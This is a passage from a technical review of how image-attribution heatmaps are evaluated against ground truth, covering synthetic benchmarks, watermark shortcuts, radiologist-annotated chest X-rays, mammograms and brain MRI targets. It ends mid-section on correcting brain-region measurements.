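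*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that deconvolution, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some variants of LRP are also insensitive to the upper layers of VGG-16. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is weak evidence that a heatmap is correct, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

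### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, one of which learned to name the object in each image and the other the scene. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with one of ten kinds of object (such as a dog or a backpack) pasted onto one of ten kinds of scene (such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest). Every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so the object gives no information about the scene.

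Yang and Kim confirmed that the two classifiers relied on different parts of the images by removing each part and measuring accuracy. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, without reducing the scene classifier's. Replacing the scenes with grey reduced the scene classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 9.8%, without reducing the object classifier's.

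For each heatmap, scaled to values between 0 and 1, they took the average score $G$ over the object's pixels. The model contrast score is the difference between the two networks:

$$\text{MCS} = G(\text{object classifier}) - G(\text{scene classifier})$$

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods, while the plain gradient had low contrast. A second test uses only the scene classifier. Pasting a dog over bamboo hides evidence useful to that classifier, so the patch should receive less attribution with the dog than without it. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this expectation most often.

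In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's logits almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient still highlighted the dog in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim therefore questioned methods that multiply by the image. However, they counted only positive attribution. If the dog's pixels contribute +3 and −3, their Integrated Gradients scores can correctly sum to zero, but dropping the negative scores leaves 3.

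They also trained ten scene classifiers on data in which dogs appeared in one scene class, two classes, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest images had dogs in all ten datasets. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on these images by 14 to 21 percentage points when at most six classes had dogs, and made almost no difference when seven or more did. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this drop, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline for all ten classifiers.

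BAM relies only on the relative claim that the object matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier. This is enough to reject a heatmap that hardly changes between the two networks. It doesn't imply that the scene classifier's heatmap should leave the object blank, because that network may have to process the object to discount it.

### Photographs with reassigned labels

A bamboo forest is recognizable without a dog, so a network can ignore the dog even when the dog predicts the label. The accuracy check only partly rules this out, since it uses dogless forests that the network never saw in training. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided the problem by making every other feature useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss, so that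 neither the bird nor its surroundings predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label was positive. A network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it.

More generally, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy without the artefact to

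$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

Their mask covers every place where an artefact could appear, even in photographs without one, as in the linear task of XAI-TRIS. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights with five kinds of artefact: a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, relevance mass accuracy should have been close to 1.

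None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP) consistently came close. Gradient SHAP did best, averaging 0.69 when the mask covered 40% of the image, where chance is 0.40. Heatmaps also tended to miss the region when the watermark was absent, even though its absence was the only possible reason for a confident negative answer. Attribution to the artefact should have risen with accuracy during training, but it clearly did so only for Gradient SHAP on watermarks.

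When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird becomes useful again, and Shapley values give a lower limit for the artefact's share. With $r = 0.8$, a perfect network gets 100% right with the artefact, at most 80% with only the bird, and 50% with neither. If it reaches 80% with only the bird, the artefact adds 50 points when it is added first and 20 when it is added second, an average of 35. The bird adds 30 or 0, an average of 15. The artefact's share is therefore at least 35/50, or 0.70. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but only its attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. Its attribution to the other artefacts did not show this trend.

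Reassigning labels proves that a network needs the artefact, but the network may also use other parts of the image. For example, it might compare the centre of a photograph with the surroundings to tell whether the photograph was dimmed or shows a dark bird. Attribution to the surroundings would then be faithful, although Zhou and colleagues count it as an error. This is less of a problem for watermarks, which a network can recognize without using the rest of the image.

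### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

Engineers usually have only one network and don't know which shortcut it may have learned. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and most heatmaps highlighted the background. Zhou and colleagues repeated the training and found that a network could also classify the animals alone with high accuracy, so a ground-truth mask of just the background is not the only correct answer.

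The heatmaps were less useful for finding mislabeled training images. The 2020 study compared heatmaps from a network trained on an image's correct label with those from a network trained on the wrong one. The two sets were similar for every method, with a structural similarity index between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stricter check of what each network had learned, with model-based ground truth as in FunnyBirds. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They added the same signal to test images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the class with the planted signal. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time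 counted as relying on the signal, and networks that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal counted as normal.

They showed tagged images to both kinds of network and measured the structural similarity between each heatmap and a mask of the tag. In each cell below, the first number is for networks that rely on the tag and the second is for normal networks.

| Method | Age from hand X-rays | Arthritis from knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
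|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Of the methods tested, guided backpropagation matches the tag most closely, both in networks that rely on the tag and in networks that do not. On the dog photographs, the gradient matches the tag better for normal networks than for those that use it. Structural similarity also rises when two pictures are dark in the same places, so the scores for normal networks probably exaggerate how brightly the tag appears. This effect does not as easily explain why the gaps between the two kinds of network are so small. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background shortcut, even to someone who knew about it.

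In a study with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps did not clearly reject networks that relied on a planted signal, even after being warned about such signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. An engineer who already suspects a particular tag can test it more directly, without a heatmap, by pasting it onto other images and watching the predictions.

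### Cats and dogs with watermarks

In a well-known 2019 demonstration, LRP heatmaps of horse photographs highlighted a photographer's watermark that a network had learned as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues asked whether the heatmaps would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned to use it.

The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128×128 pixels, and a translucent white watermark with a logo and text. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each class had it. In the third setting, no training image had it. For each setting, 25 small CNNs were trained, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

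The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

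The scores of the networks with confounded training fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class, so these networks had learned to rely on the watermark. They had also learned to use the animals, since they still scored 0.86 on images without watermarks.

Clark and colleagues then explained each network's outputs for every test image, once with the watermark and once without. They used deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP: the ε-rule, and an αβ-rule that gives negative contributions half the weight of positive ones. They took absolute values and calculated the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), which compares the average attribution per pixel in the watermark $W$ with the average over the whole image:

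$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p \in W} R_p}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} R_p}$$

An RIW of 1 is the chance level. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to a relevance mass accuracy of 0.24.

The table shows the averages for dog photographs. The last column shows the averages for the same photographs without the watermark, using the networks with confounded training.

| Heatmap | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training | Watermark removed, confounded training |
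|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 1.00 |

The Laplace edge filter scored 1.58 on the watermarked photographs.

Every method highlighted the watermark in every setting. Across the three settings, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between the confounded and balanced settings, which is whether the watermark was informative in training, explained only 2% to 3%. A highlighted watermark in one heatmap from one network is therefore not enough to infer that the network learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps are driven mainly by the salience of image structures,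 such as sharp edges and high intensity.

### Inverted colours and altered lightness

Salience in this sense covers both edges and large pixel values. To separate them, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. This changed neither the pictures nor the absolute values of the Laplace filter. The new networks performed about as well as before and learned the shortcut again.

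Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave watermarked images a higher RIW, but with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the watermark now lowered the RIW in all three settings. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for confounded and balanced training, but no visible shift for networks trained without watermarks.

The three methods that reversed all multiply by the pixel value or something close to it. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the difference from a baseline, here an image of zeros, and the ε-rule is equivalent to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks without bias terms. If a watermark pixel has the value 0.9, its neighbour has 0.5, and both have gradients of the same size, the watermark pixel gets 1.8 times its neighbour's attribution. Inverting the encoding turns the zero baseline from a black image into a white one and changes the pixel values to 0.1 and 0.5, so the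 watermark pixel gets only a fifth of its neighbour's attribution.

This result is evidence that visual salience doesn't explain these three methods' attributions. The watermark is equally conspicuous under both encodings, but the attribution reverses when the encoding changes. The attributions depend on how far a pixel's value is from zero, though Integrated Gradients users can change that reference point by choosing another baseline.

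A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles from COCO, encoded by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded setting, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The shortcut was stronger than with watermarks, as AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded test images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

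For every method except deconvolution, the ratio of the lightness channel's attribution to the average for all three channels was higher for lighter images than for darker ones, however the networks had been trained. Multiplying by the input would produce this pattern even if the network treated all three channels alike. With equal gradients and average values of 0.4 for hue and saturation, raising the average lightness from 0.33 to 0.50 and then to 0.67 raises the ratio from 0.88 to 1.15 and then to 1.36.

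Deconvolution does not multiply by the input, and its heatmaps behaved differently. When the training had been confounded, they gave more weight to lightness in both darkened and lightened images. Otherwise, they showed no visible differences. One would expect this from heatmaps that reflect what the network learned, yet deconvolution does poorly in weight-randomization tests.

### How much the training changed the heatmaps

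The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training because half of the images in the pool have no watermark, and the heatmaps for those images hardly differ between settings. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. Networks trained without any watermarks had the highest RIW, which is also an effect of training. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that salience is not the only factor, but their statement that attributions are largely independent of the model is too strong given these numbers.

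Taking absolute values may have hidden some of the difference between the networks. Two watermark pixels might score +3 and +3 in a network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", but +3 and −3 in one that has learned to cancel it. The sums are 6 and 0, but both become 6 when the signs are dropped. In the weight-randomization tests, signed scores were much more sensitive to the network than absolute ones, so by dropping the signs, the watermark study discarded the information most likely to distinguish its networks.

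It is also unclear whether the heatmaps for the other two settings were wrong. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark as a suppressor variable. Networks trained without watermarks could not have learned this, but watermarks still lowered their AUROC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, where most of the watermarks are on dogs. The extra loss on confounded images suggests that the watermark pushed their outputs towards "cat". This difference is smaller than the spread between networks, but it recurs with watermarks in varying positions and with inverted colours. If the watermark did change the output, a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

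Clark and colleagues had each test image with and without the watermark, so they could have settled whether a large RIW was correct by measuring how far the watermark moved each network's logit. A large RIW would be correct if the logit moved a lot and an error if it barely moved. AUROC indicates this movement only indirectly.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of visibility more directly. They trained groups of five networks on the same artefact at increasing strengths, for example with a larger font for the watermark, while keeping the mask the same. If salience mainly determined attribution, attribution should have risen with visibility. It did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. Each group was small, but the result suggests that whether salience explains attribution depends on the method and the artefact.

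The watermark study did not test Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, none of which multiplies by the pixel value. In BAM, Grad-CAM in particular responded well to differences in training. But the gradient and SmoothGrad gave many false alarms in the 2022 hospital-tag tests, and all three methods fell short on the relabeled birds, so avoiding this multiplication does not make a heatmap reliable.

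## Chest X-rays annotated by radiologists

Most medical benchmarks compare heatmaps with outlines or boxes that radiologists draw around a disease. As with object masks, the network may have used something other than the annotated region. With X-rays, radiologists also often disagree about where a disease begins and ends, and hospital images contain many possible shortcuts, such as the tubes and pacemakers of patients already in treatment.

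### The CheXlocalize benchmark

The best-known benchmark of this kind is CheXlocalize, which a team at Stanford University published in 2022. Its test set has 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten findings. Some findings, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), are large and have a fairly fixed position, while others, such as lung lesions, can be small or appear almost anywhere. One finding, "support devices", covers tubes and pacemakers rather than a disease.

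These outlines are the ground-truth masks. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two radiologists is the human benchmark. All five knew which findings were present and only had to locate them.

The team trained three kinds of CNN on X-rays whose labels did not include locations. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on all three, and LRP, occlusion, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM on DenseNet-121 only. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern shared by the last feature maps, regardless of class.

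To turn a heatmap into a region, the team used Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off $t$ that best separates the scores into a low group and a high group:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\big(\mu_1(t)-\mu_0(t)\big)^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cut-off, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average scores. Suppose 80 pixels score 0.1, ten score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. A cut between 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.058, and a cut between 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.051. The first value is larger, so the region contains the 20 pixels that score 0.5 or 0.9. The team also tried cut-offs tuned on separate images for the best overlap, which made no significant difference to the comparison with the radiologists.

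They then calculated the average IoU between region and mask, and the hit rate, which is the pointing game without a margin. Findings that the network missed did not count against the heatmaps. *MedicalPatchNet* has since used the same two measures to evaluate a network designed to be explainable through separate image patches.

### Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was still 24.0% below the human benchmark and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. Good classification did not guarantee good localization. The network recognized support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixel fell on a device only 35.5% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points.

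On consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double the benchmark radiologists', possibly in part because the radiologists drew smaller outlines. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that their outlines typically had only 68% of the area of those drawn by the ground-truth radiologists, although both groups had the same instructions. At that ratio, IoU can't exceed 0.68 even if the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one. Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the benchmark radiologists' hit rate on any finding.

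Grad-CAM localized larger findings more accurately. Predicted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding. It fell by 0.42 from the least to the most elongated example, and also fell for irregular shapes. The team suspected that the low resolution of the heatmaps caused these differences. Chance probably contributes to the effect of size, since the IoU expected by chance is higher for larger masks.

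The team also reported that IoU rose with the network's confidence (rank correlation 0.28 over all findings) and suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use when its confidence is high. But for this analysis they emptied the region whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off. This set the IoU of low-confidence detections to zero, which created some of the correlation. They analysed hit rate without this step, and its correlation with confidence was significant for only four of the ten findings.

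### Average masks and trained localization models

Human radiologists are a demanding comparison. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a very simple one in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, the average of all the masks in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the network. For an upper comparison, they trained models directly on the annotations: a U-Net for outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and a RetinaNet for boxes around pneumonia.

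Each heatmap's score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does not require choosing a single cut-off. At each cut-off, precision is the share of pixels above it that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask's pixels that are above it. A random heatmap's score is about equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

The table shows the best and worst of eight attribution methods. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole image regions, and Smooth Integrated Gradients combines Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad.

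| Heatmap or model | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Model trained on annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI significantly beat the average mask on either dataset. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and Smooth Integrated Gradients located the disease better with random network weights than with trained ones.

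Arun and colleagues also randomized the network's weights and measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the originals. A method passed if this similarity was lower than the similarity between heatmaps for two randomly chosen X-rays. XRAI failed on both datasets. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both, although the last two had failed a similar test on ImageNet. This may be because chest X-rays look much alike, so heatmaps that trace edges may be similar even for different patients, which would make the test easier to pass.

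To test repeatability, the researchers compared heatmaps from two separately trained copies of the same network. To test reproducibility, they compared heatmaps from two different architectures. On pneumothorax, XRAI had the highest structural similarity of the heatmap methods, 0.64 between copies and 0.49 between architectures, while two U-Nets reached 0.98. The U-Nets' agreement is unsurprising because they had learned to draw the same outlines. Two classifiers may reach the same accuracy using different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Low similarity therefore doesn't prove that either heatmap is wrong, though it is a practical problem for a doctor whose software changes.

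### Boxes on mammograms

Biopsies can make an annotation more certain. *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024) used mammograms of 1,496 women with cancer confirmed by pathology and 1,496 women without. Three breast radiologists together drew boxes around the cancers, consulting the pathology reports.

In a study by Cerekci and colleagues, a ResNet-50 found 69% of the cancers in the test set. In the pointing game, with a margin of 15 pixels on a 512×512-pixel image, Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Eigen-CAM 0.35 and Grad-CAM++ 0.30. The differences between methods were not statistically significant. The researchers did not report a chance level, so it is hard to tell how much better than random these scores are.

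When only the cancers that the network had detected were counted, the scores were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.31. The heatmap peaks must therefore have fallen on missed cancers about as often as on detected ones, so a doctor could not have used a peak's position to tell whether the network had detected the tumour.

### How a fixed cut-off changes the ranking

IoU requires a cut-off, unlike AUPRC and the pointing game. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) measured how much the choice of cut-off matters, using 500 photographs of skin lesions with outlines. The table shows the average IoU for five of the seven methods, with each heatmap scaled to the range 0 to 1.

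| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with 0.7, although its score never changes. It assigns importance to whole patches of the image, and here its heatmaps were in effect already divided into "important" and "unimportant". The other methods' importance values are spread over a range, so their heatmaps cover less of the lesion as the cut-off rises.

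Aksoy proposes using the area under the IoU curve for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a single cut-off, but it favors methods whose regions stay the same as the cut-off changes. LIME comes second by this measure, even though Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad overlaps the lesions better at a cut-off of 0.3. If each method were scored at its own best cut-off, as in tests of weakly supervised localization on photographs, LIME would rank lower.

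Qiu found a similar effect for class activation maps on X-rays. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% of the heatmap's range increased the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 0.53 to 0.59, but halved the share with an IoU of at least 0.5, from 0.14 to 0.07. Whether the higher cut-off appears to improve the results therefore depends on how much overlap counts as success.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

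Newer studies still find a large gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, averaged the original CheXlocalize hit rates over the nine findings other than support devices and added a random baseline. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from a different hospital and tested it on CheXlocalize. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used a public DenseNet-121 on the smaller CheXlocalize validation set.

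| Reported by | Grad-CAM hit rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gosai and colleagues | 0.60 | radiologists 0.80, random 0.12 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | 0.58 | radiologists 0.89 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | 0.38 | shuffled control 0.25 |

The studies used different findings and images, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the last study, only 21% of Grad-CAM's attribution lay inside the radiologists' outlines, but Sadanandan and Behzadan still used the CNN as a positive control because it did better than the shuffled control on every measure. The attention heatmaps of the general medical vision-language models they tested did not match the parts of the image that affected the models' answers.

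A random point is a weak baseline for chest X-rays because patients are X-rayed in similar positions and their organs appear in predictable places. Gosai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the grid square that best showed an enlarged heart. It consistently picked squares near the centre and was right 89% of the time.

Qiu's stricter baseline keeps the size of the box drawn from each heatmap but moves it to a shifted, random or central position, using whichever position scores best for each finding. On ChestX-ray14, which has 984 annotated boxes, this baseline scored perfectly for cardiomegaly at a lenient threshold, so the cardiomegaly results provide no evidence of localization. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the baseline on only two to four of the other seven findings. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's average accuracy was 0.598 and the baseline's was 0.606.

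The task was possible, since the benchmark radiologists' boxes beat their control under the same rules on four to seven of the seven or eight findings. The counts depended on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group of radiologists served as the ground truth. Much of the apparent localization in X-ray heatmaps may therefore come from where a disease usually appears.

### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

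In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks rely on something other than the disease by removing the clinically relevant part of the image. They used 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest collection and five findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumonia and pneumothorax. They removed the lungs either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered most of the heart.

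Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle missing still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 on every finding, and at least 0.85 for effusion. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for cardiomegaly. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs removed found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

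This experiment shows that the rest of the image contains information about the label, which is data-based ground truth. A network trained on complete X-rays might not use that information. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used masked images to test networks trained on complete ones. For all five findings, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the exact lung area visible, they were near or below chance for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

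Some of this is medically reasonable. Effusion collects around the lungs, where an exact lung mask may cut it off, and the heart lies between the lungs. Performance recovered when the researchers widened the visible area. Masked X-rays also differ from the complete ones used to train the network, just as the altered images in a deletion test differ from training images. But these explanations don't easily account for the good results with the rectangle missing.

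Shortcuts often fail on images from another hospital. On ChestX-ray14, networks trained without the rectangle scored only 0.52 to 0.58, while those trained on complete images scored 0.56 to 0.72. This fits the shortcut explanation but supports it only weakly. The networks trained on masked images were tested on complete X-rays, which they had never seen, and networks trained on the lungs alone also did poorly.

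In photographs of the eye, by contrast, glaucoma networks scored 0.78 with only the optic disc visible and 0.58 or less without it. These scores suggest that the networks used the disc, but they don't show which property of it they used. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup inside the disc relative to the disc itself, whereas the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area for one class only, the AUROC of networks trained on isolated discs rose to 1.0, so these networks were sensitive to the size of the visible area. A heatmap on the optic disc would match an expert's mask even if the network had used the wrong property of the disc.

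### Two explanations for a misplaced heatmap

Sourget and colleagues found SHAP heatmaps for cardiomegaly that highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. A pacemaker does not enlarge the heart, but patients with heart disease are more likely to have one, so a network could learn to use it as a shortcut. Attribution on the pacemaker falls outside an expert's mask of the heart and is therefore scored as an error. The masking results make it plausible that the heatmap correctly showed what the network used, but a further test, such as editing out the pacemaker and measuring the change in the output, would be needed to confirm this or rule it out.

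The CheXlocalize team acknowledged that in their results, too, it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether the network or the attribution method had failed. The 29.4% gap in hit rate therefore measures the network and Grad-CAM together.

Qiu's method, PACE, produces a heatmap that agrees better with radiologists but worse with the classifier. It multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. A separate network, which never saw a disease label, produces the second map. The table shows each heatmap's agreement with the ChestX-ray14 boxes and its rank correlation with an occlusion map of the classifier.

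| Heatmap for DenseNet-121 | Share of boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| PACE | 0.64 | 0.15 |

PACE finds more of the expert boxes because it adds information the classifier never had. A benchmark based only on those boxes would rank it first as an explanation, although Qiu recommends it only for locating disease. PACE fell behind both other methods when Qiu used different rules for drawing a box around the highlighted pixels.

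Occlusion is an imperfect reference too, because it alters the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for breast MRI, found that which of the two best class-specific methods ranked higher depended on how the researchers designed the occlusion tests.

### Whether expert outlines are the right standard

Experts disagree with each other, which is one argument against using their outlines. In CheXlocalize, radiologists who knew that a finding was present still placed their point outside the other group's outline about one time in five. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for cardiomegaly. A heatmap can therefore score lower for differing from an outline by as much as two qualified readers differ from each other.

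Dataset builders handle disagreement between radiologists in different ways. According to *Beyond the First Read* (2025), three radiologists independently annotated each training image in the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, while five reached a consensus on each test image. A consensus gives researchers a single mask to score against, but it hides how much the radiologists differed, as do Cerekci and colleagues' joint boxes. In ChestX-ray14, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label.

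Experts can also miss signs, and they outline the finding rather than all the evidence for it. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest, so a network that did the same would need the chest wall, which lies outside the mask. A network might also use a real sign of disease that radiologists have not learned to recognize. The resident's result of two out of 35 shows that networks can extract information a trained reader does not see. An outline based on what experts see can't show whether that information is medical or accidental.

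Expert outlines are the right standard for judging heatmaps that clinicians use to locate disease, especially when pathology has confirmed the disease. A doctor who sees a highlighted area next to the word "cancer" will probably look for the cancer there. If the tumour is elsewhere, the heatmap has misled the doctor, even if it shows exactly what the network used. But a heatmap may be the wrong tool for locating disease. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detection or segmentation model instead, and theirs located disease considerably better than any of the heatmaps.

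Clinicians might use a heatmap as a warning, distrusting a diagnosis when the highlighted area makes no anatomical sense. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at three sites by checking whether the concentration of attribution in the chest area separated correct positive findings from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM scored 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69.

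In Vietnam, 57% of the positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the error rate. The heatmap measure is crude because it treats the whole chest as a plausible location, so it can't detect a heatmap on the wrong part of a lung. A finer check would need an outline of the disease, but there is no disease to outline when the finding is false.

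## Brain scans with prediction targets tied to one region

When a heatmap for a chest X-ray misses the radiologist's outline, either the network or the attribution method may be wrong. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tried to rule out the first possibility for brain scans. They used about 45,000 unaltered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and constructed the prediction targets so that the necessary information came from a known part of the brain.

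The team had found that attribution methods could contradict each other on the same network, which estimated people's ages from their brain scans. They compared its heatmaps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for matched healthy people. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation assigned more importance to the fluid-filled ventricles in the middle of the brain in patients than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient assigned less. SmoothGrad and LRP can legitimately disagree because SmoothGrad measures sensitivity and LRP measures contributions. But Input×Gradient also aims to measure contributions, and it disagreed with LRP.

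### How to tie a measurement to one region

UK Biobank supplies measurements of many brain regions, such as the volume of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. The raw volume is a poor target for this test because people with large brains tend to have large hippocampi. A network could estimate it from the rest of the brain, and a heatmap that highlighted the rest of the brain would then be correct. Siegel and colleagues therefore corrected each measurement in four steps:

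1. They collected measurements of other regions, starting from a set of 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They left out everything related to the target. For the left hippocampus, this meant the volume and brightness of both hippocampi.
2. They extracted the principal components of these measurements. These are weighted sums that capture as much of the shared variation as possible, such as differences in overall brain size.
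3. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the target measurement from the components.
4. They kept the residual, the part of the measurement that the regression could not predict, as the new target.

If $t$ is the raw measurement and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are a person's component scores, the corrected target is $r$ in

$$t = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j z_j + r$$

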